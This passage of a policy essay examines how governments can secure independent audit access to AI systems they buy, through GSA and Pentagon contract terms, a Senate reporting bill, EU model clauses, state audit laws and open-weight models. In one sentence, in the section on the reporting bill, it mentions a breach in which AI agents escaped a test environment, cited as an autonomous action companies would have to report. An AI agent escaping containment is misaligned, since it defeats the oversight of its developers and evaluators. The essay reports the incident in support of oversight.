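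Under the final clause, a contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance. A laboratory in the middle of a test could therefore collect a week of results from the wrong version before learning of the change. Access to the new model beforehand would be more useful. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the part of GSA's clause that combines notice of a change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer.

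The value of an evaluation window depends on its length and the rate limit. If the laboratory had the 30 days that the March draft proposed for a major version and could send 200 queries a day, it could submit 6,000 reports, or 1,000 in English and in each of five other languages. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, too wide to detect a five-point difference reliably. In the 15 days proposed for a minor version, the margin would be about 6 points. The agency would also need to have hired the laboratory already, because 30 days is little time to arrange a contract, security approvals and a test. The March draft would not have obliged the vendor to keep the old model running if the new one did badly.

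### Companies that might leave

Some companies warned that the clause would reduce the government's choice of AI. TechNet (2026), another technology trade association, argued that the March draft would force companies to maintain a separate product for the government, which new firms could least afford. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the June draft, arguing that GSA had no authority to issue a government-wide rule and that the terms did not fit commercial practice. Many contractor groups asked only for revisions, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule* (2026).

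GSA kept the clause but accepted many of the requested changes, so the companies' predictions about the earlier drafts may no longer hold. The companies also had an obvious interest in making those drafts sound unworkable. Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

For auditing, the more immediate danger may be that agencies buy AI outside GSA. FedScoop (2026) reported that Palantir's Menaka Kalaskar said at GSA's July hearing that agencies might have to look for contracts elsewhere if GSA kept the rule as written. An agency could do this without any company leaving the federal market. The Army, for example, awarded the Maven Smart System contract itself. A testing right in GSA's clause does not help auditors of systems that the government bought under other contracts.

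### The Pentagon's templates and a reporting bill

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October in a memorandum from John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the memorandum's three templates. The office that needs an AI system uses the first to choose how much information to require from vendors. The second lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third supplies wording for the contract. Compliance with the White House's two principles is mandatory, but each part of the Pentagon can adapt the language to the risk of its purchase.

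The templates make documentation part of a company's bid, which is the right time to require it because the Pentagon does not yet depend on the product. They could give officials some outside-the-box access, but they cover documents about truthfulness and neutrality, not experiments on a working system. A model could satisfy both principles and still misidentify objects, for example by labeling irrigation pipes as rockets.

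The guidance also accepts that a contractor further from the developer will usually have less information. This is realistic, but it could mean that the Pentagon learns least about systems with the longest supply chains, where an auditor most needs to know which company did what. An official buying the triage assistant could adapt the templates to add test access for an outside laboratory, but nothing in Harper's account suggests that officials have to.

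Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to make large AI contractors report to the Pentagon throughout a contract. Their bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The defence secretary would have 180 days after it became law to issue the regulations. Companies would then have to:

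- describe their security practices and who has access to model weights;
- disclose suspected material incidents, evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions;
- certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete;
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours;
- report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days.

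The $100 million threshold would probably cover the largest developers, since the July 2025 agreements were worth up to $200 million each. Actual spending could fall below that ceiling, so the regulations would need to specify whether the threshold applies to a contract's ceiling or to the amount spent. The threshold could also miss a developer that supplies the Pentagon only through an integrator, as in the triage case, because the integrator holds the government contract.

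The reports would cover matters that black-box tests often miss. An event like the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, looks like the kind of autonomous action a company would have to disclose. The seven-day period would start only when the company discovered that a problem was material, so the company would have some room to delay. The Pentagon would also rely largely on the company's own account. The reports could help an independent auditor decide what to test, but they would go to the Pentagon, which would have good security reasons to keep many of them secret.

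## Whether a government customer can secure access for independent auditors

GSA's clause lets federal agencies test the language models they buy, and the Senate bill would send companies' reports to the Pentagon. Neither gives access to anyone outside government. If an agency wants a university laboratory to examine its triage assistant, it can write that access into its own contract, rely on a law that requires it, or choose a model that the laboratory can examine without the developer's permission.

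### The case for using contracts

A government can set contract terms without waiting for its legislature. It can tell bidders that an outside laboratory will test the winning system and, if one objects, buy from another. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that purchasing requirements can influence a new weapon while engineers are designing it, whereas a legal review assesses whether armed forces may lawfully use it. The triage integrator, for instance, could easily record what each filter did to a report if it knew from the start that an auditor would want those records.

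Bidders can also include the cost of an audit in their price. Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for their most basic audit was $600,000, which would add 3% to a $20 million contract but 60% to a $1 million one. A small agency would need to narrow the test or share the cost with other agencies.

The terms a large customer secures may spread to other customers. The Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems. A developer that built a test interface for the Pentagon might offer it to other customers at little extra cost.

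A contract can also cover the exact system an agency uses. New laws on AI audits mostly concern the companies that develop the largest models, but the fault in the triage assistant may be in the integrator's filters.

Brundage and colleagues see procurement rules as a compromise between requiring audits across the industry and doing nothing. They want governments to require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence, and to specify the risks the audit must cover, how much assurance it must give and what accreditation the auditor needs. They acknowledge that this would not cover developers that don't sell to governments.

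### The limits of governing by contract

Procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that contracts are a poor substitute for public law. The article is about vendors trying to limit how the military uses their models. If the government sought access for auditors, it would be making the demand and the vendor would be resisting, so some of Tillipman's objections would be weaker and others stronger.

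A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If the agency and the integrator agreed to ignore the laboratory's access, the laboratory normally could not enforce it. English law lets a contract give an outsider the right to enforce a term, but lawyers commonly draft contracts to exclude that right.

The parties can also change a contract without public debate. OpenAI negotiated its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon in a few days and announced amendments by 2 March, after a public backlash. The company published some of the wording but did not identify the type of contract. An agency could drop an auditor's access through a similar amendment, and outsiders might never learn that the access had existed.

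Officials may be able to waive a requirement for auditor access without changing the contract. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board to waive requirements that slow AI adoption, and lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers". *Governance as a "Blocker"* warns that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the workforce that would have to judge such waivers.

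Access can also end before auditors need it. Anthropic's prototype agreement with the Pentagon was for two years. If the triage contract also ended after two years and the committee learned of the problem in the third year, the laboratory might have no system to test unless the contract had required someone to preserve it.

The agency could also fail to appoint an auditor. This is probably the most serious weakness of relying on contracts, because neither party would have broken the contract. Better terms between the agency and the vendor cannot solve this, so someone with authority over the agency, such as a legislature, has to require it to commission an audit.

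Tillipman points out that a vendor that objects to how the government uses its model usually has to keep working and seek money later, perhaps years after the disputed use. This rule helps a government customer because the customer can demand access for an auditor without immediately losing the system. But "other transactions" do not automatically include the rule, and a separate agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern the model.

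Lock-in makes the government's threats less credible. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites media reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. A vendor whose system is that hard to remove has little reason to fear a contract term that lets the customer suspend the system if an auditor cannot get access.

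The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal despite the disruption to itself, so a government can carry out such a threat when its leaders care enough. Those leaders cared about freedom to use the model, and it is much less certain that they would accept similar disruption for an audit. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee AI, especially the data systems behind it. That would make it easier to leave a vendor, though they acknowledge the upfront costs.

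### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) let a public body audit its supplier once a calendar year or in relation to a substantial modification of the system. The public body can have an independent auditor do all or part of the audit. The supplier must provide the information the public body requires, make staff available for interviews and open its premises.

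If the audit finds a breach, the public body sets a deadline for correcting it, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. The public body pays the auditor. It also pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs, unless the audit shows that the supplier failed to meet its obligations. A supplier cannot suspend its obligations because of a dispute over the fee.

These terms would give the triage laboratory good outside-the-box access. The supplier's technical documentation must be detailed enough for a third party to assess whether the system complies with the contract. It must include dated and signed test reports, and describe any pre-trained model from another company and its licensing arrangements. The laboratory would therefore learn whose model the integrator licenses and could check whether the licence forbids testing.

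The terms are weaker on experiments. They do not mention query limits or test tools, and do not require the supplier to keep the system unchanged during an audit. They also contain no flow-down clause, so the developer could refuse to answer the laboratory's questions. The public body may publish the audit's conclusions but does not have to, and the auditor has no separate right to publish.

The audit assesses whether the supplier has met its obligations, so what the buyer writes into the contract matters. The EU model clauses leave the annexes for accuracy and robustness almost blank. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the clauses primarily "an empty regulatory shell" and doubts that many public bodies have the skills to fill it. Suppliers may then set the standards for their own systems.

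For the triage assistant, the agency could require that a report and its translation receive the same priority in at least 95% of pairs. If the laboratory tested 400 pairs and found matching priorities in 360, the rate would be 90%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which would be good evidence of a breach. If the agency had left the annex blank, the same result might have no contractual consequence.

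The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also offers a light version for AI that is not high-risk. Sanchez-Graells noted in 2023 that the light version had no default audit terms and predicted that most purchases would use it. A defence agency might choose it because EU law does not classify military systems as high-risk. But the agency could still use the full version, which buyers can apply even to algorithms that do not legally count as AI.

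The European Commission published the clauses in 2023 for voluntary use by public bodies, and it describes the 2025 text as a working document that does not reflect its official position. The clauses therefore show what a buyer can ask for, but not what suppliers have accepted or how well the audits work.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of algorithmic fairness at a public employment agency, recommends that public bodies obtain documentation, operational data and evaluation information before they deploy a high-risk system, because otherwise they may be unable to oversee it. It also advises regulators not to rely solely on fixed test procedures and to make organisations justify their methods. In the triage contract, this would mean fixing the 95% standard and letting the laboratory choose how to test for it.

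### Laws that require audits or access

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, including large language models, even without a contract. It can do so to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, according to the Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it through an API or source code. A draft of the procedural rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

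Outsiders can therefore gain access, but only if the Commission appoints them to work on its behalf. Article 92 does not give a university laboratory the right to test a model on its own initiative.

The act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the triage assistant. If the developer also sold the rented model commercially in the EU, the Commission could still evaluate it, but the Commission's experts would have no access to the integrator's filters and probably little interest in how one agency's reports are ranked.

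The EU postponed several of the act's deadlines in 2026, partly because technical standards were late, so civilian agencies will have to wait for some of its protections. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, buyers can put similar duties in their contracts.

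Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The requirement starts in January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment cannot depend on the results. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. "Materials" clearly includes unredacted documents, but the act does not specify whether auditors can query a model or inspect its weights.

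The auditor may see more than the state does. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency are entitled only to a redacted copy. When a developer removes information, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits.

The audit checks whether a developer follows the act's rules on managing catastrophic risks, including whether it follows its own published plan. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An auditor could find that a developer had fully complied with a weak plan. The act would not help the triage laboratory, because a badly ranked report is not in itself a catastrophe and the definition excludes lawful federal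 government activity.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue a developer must have before the audit duty applies. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each.

New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after months of talks that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

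California enacted two laws in September 2026 on who may carry out audits. One creates a process for the state to designate expert verification organisations. The other requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from "covered" audits, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports. These assess the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

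The official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists no duty for developers to give the designated organisations access. The register may help a customer find a competent auditor, but the auditor would still need a contract or another law to gain access. Registration could also hinder a university that tests systems only occasionally, if its work counted as a covered audit.

### Buying open-weight models

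An agency can avoid some of these disputes by requiring an open-weight model. The laboratory could then download the weights, run as many queries as its computers allow and repeat the test years later on the same version. It could also inspect the model's activations without the developer's permission. Running the model may be expensive, because at 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, and one with a trillion needs 2 terabytes.

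Open weights also make it easier to change suppliers, because several companies can host the same model. According to Will, more than 230 companies made this argument in a July 2026 letter, which also warned that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The signatories included Nvidia and Meta, which have commercial interests in open models, but also OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed ones.

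Open weights do not come with the training data. If the laboratory found that the model gave translated reports a lower priority, it could look for the mechanism in the activations but might be unable to tell whether training examples had caused the fault.

The laboratory would also be unable to inspect the integrator's software or any version of the model the integrator had fine-tuned, so it could still miss a filter that moved translations to the bottom.

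The laboratory would also need the deployed configuration, meaning the settings and components in use. The integrator could supply a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash would show that the laboratory had the same file as the integrator, but not that the assistant was using it, so the laboratory would still have to compare its results with the live assistant's answers.

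Open weights create a security risk for a defence agency. An adversary who learned which model the agency used could study the same weights, and might then write documents that the assistant would wrongly rank as unimportant. The agency might also have to accept a less capable model. White House officials said in August 2026 that the federal government would review only closed models for security risks for the time being, so buyers of open models may have to arrange more of their own testing.

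An open model would probably be worth requiring for the triage assistant if it did the job nearly as well as a closed one, but the agency would still need contract terms that covered the integrator.

### What an auditor-access clause would contain

*The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes contract terms for AI in public spaces that come close to what the laboratory needs. Every contract would provide for independent access to documentation and list the data, models, logs, interfaces and staff available for inspection or interview. Review rights would also cover suppliers whose work is material to the system, and the contract would name an office that could pause the system's use.

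The table adapts these ideas to the triage assistant and compares them with existing texts. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Term for the triage assistant | Similar terms elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The parliamentary committee chooses the laboratory. The agency and integrator can object only over security or a conflict of interest | The EU clauses let the buyer choose; Illinois lets the developer choose |
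| Access level | 10,000 queries, at 1,000 or more a day, plus logs, instructions and filter settings | GSA's clause covers government tests; the EU clauses cover information, staff and premises |
| Test environment | A separate copy of the assistant with the model version, instructions and filters in current use | Under the EU clauses, the supplier must run tests in the buyer's environment on request |
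| Version freeze | The test copy stays unchanged for 30 days | None in the EU clauses, the GSA clause or the Illinois act |
| Confidentiality | The laboratory protects weights, source code and secret documents, but may disclose its methods and error rates | Illinois allows on-site review and limits on copying |
| Publication | The laboratory publishes its report after a 30-day security check, with a reason for each deletion | The EU clauses let the buyer publish conclusions; Illinois makes the developer publish a redacted report |
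| Flow-down | The integrator obtains matching commitments from the developer and cloud host, or discloses their refusal in its bid | *The urban right to AI* proposes review rights over important suppliers; GSA's clause reaches those that handle government data |
| Remedy | The agency withholds a growing share of the fee until the laboratory gets access | The EU clauses set a deadline, then declare default; Illinois imposes civil penalties |

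The committee would appoint the laboratory because the agency might be reluctant to commission an audit. The contract would oblige the integrator to admit whoever the committee chose, but parliament would have to bind the agency, perhaps by making the system's funding conditional on the audit. Parliament could also require the agency to report any waiver to the committee. These steps might need legislation or a budget vote, so the government would lose some of the speed that makes contracts attractive.

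The audit's question should determine the level of access, as Goyal and colleagues recommend. At 1,000 queries a day, the laboratory could finish its 9,600-query comparison in ten days and use the rest of the 30-day freeze to recheck surprising results. If the committee might later want to search for unknown faults, the agency could ask bidders to quote a price for optional access to the model's internals.

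Freezing a test copy would let the integrator keep installing security patches on the live assistant. If the developer served the model through an API, it would have to keep the old version available for those 30 days. The laboratory could send the same few prompts each day to check that nothing had changed, and compare some of its results with those from ordinary staff accounts.

The published result would then apply only to a named model version and set of filters. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings include the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. After an update, the laboratory might need to retest only a few hundred matched pairs to renew its finding.

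If a defence agency decided what to delete from the report, it could remove embarrassing findings as well as secrets. Someone with security clearance who answered to the committee could settle disputes over deletions. The contract should also bar the companies from suing over findings made in good faith. Brundage and colleagues warn that fear of such lawsuits could lead auditors to avoid the highest-risk systems.

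Withholding money is a more credible remedy than suspending a system that the agency cannot replace. If the monthly fee were $400,000, the agency could withhold 5% after one week without access and add another 5% each week, reaching $80,000 a month after four weeks. The contract would have to require the integrator to keep the assistant running during this time. A wealthy integrator might still choose to lose the money rather than grant access, so the agency would also need the right to end the contract and a realistic plan for replacing the assistant.

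Flow-down would probably be the hardest term to obtain, because integrators have little leverage over developers. If integrators had to disclose a developer's refusal in their bids, the agency could compare an assistant built on that developer's closed model with one built on an open-weight model or on a model whose developer accepted the audit. If the agency still chose the closed model, it should not withhold payment from the integrator because of access that the developer had refused from the start.
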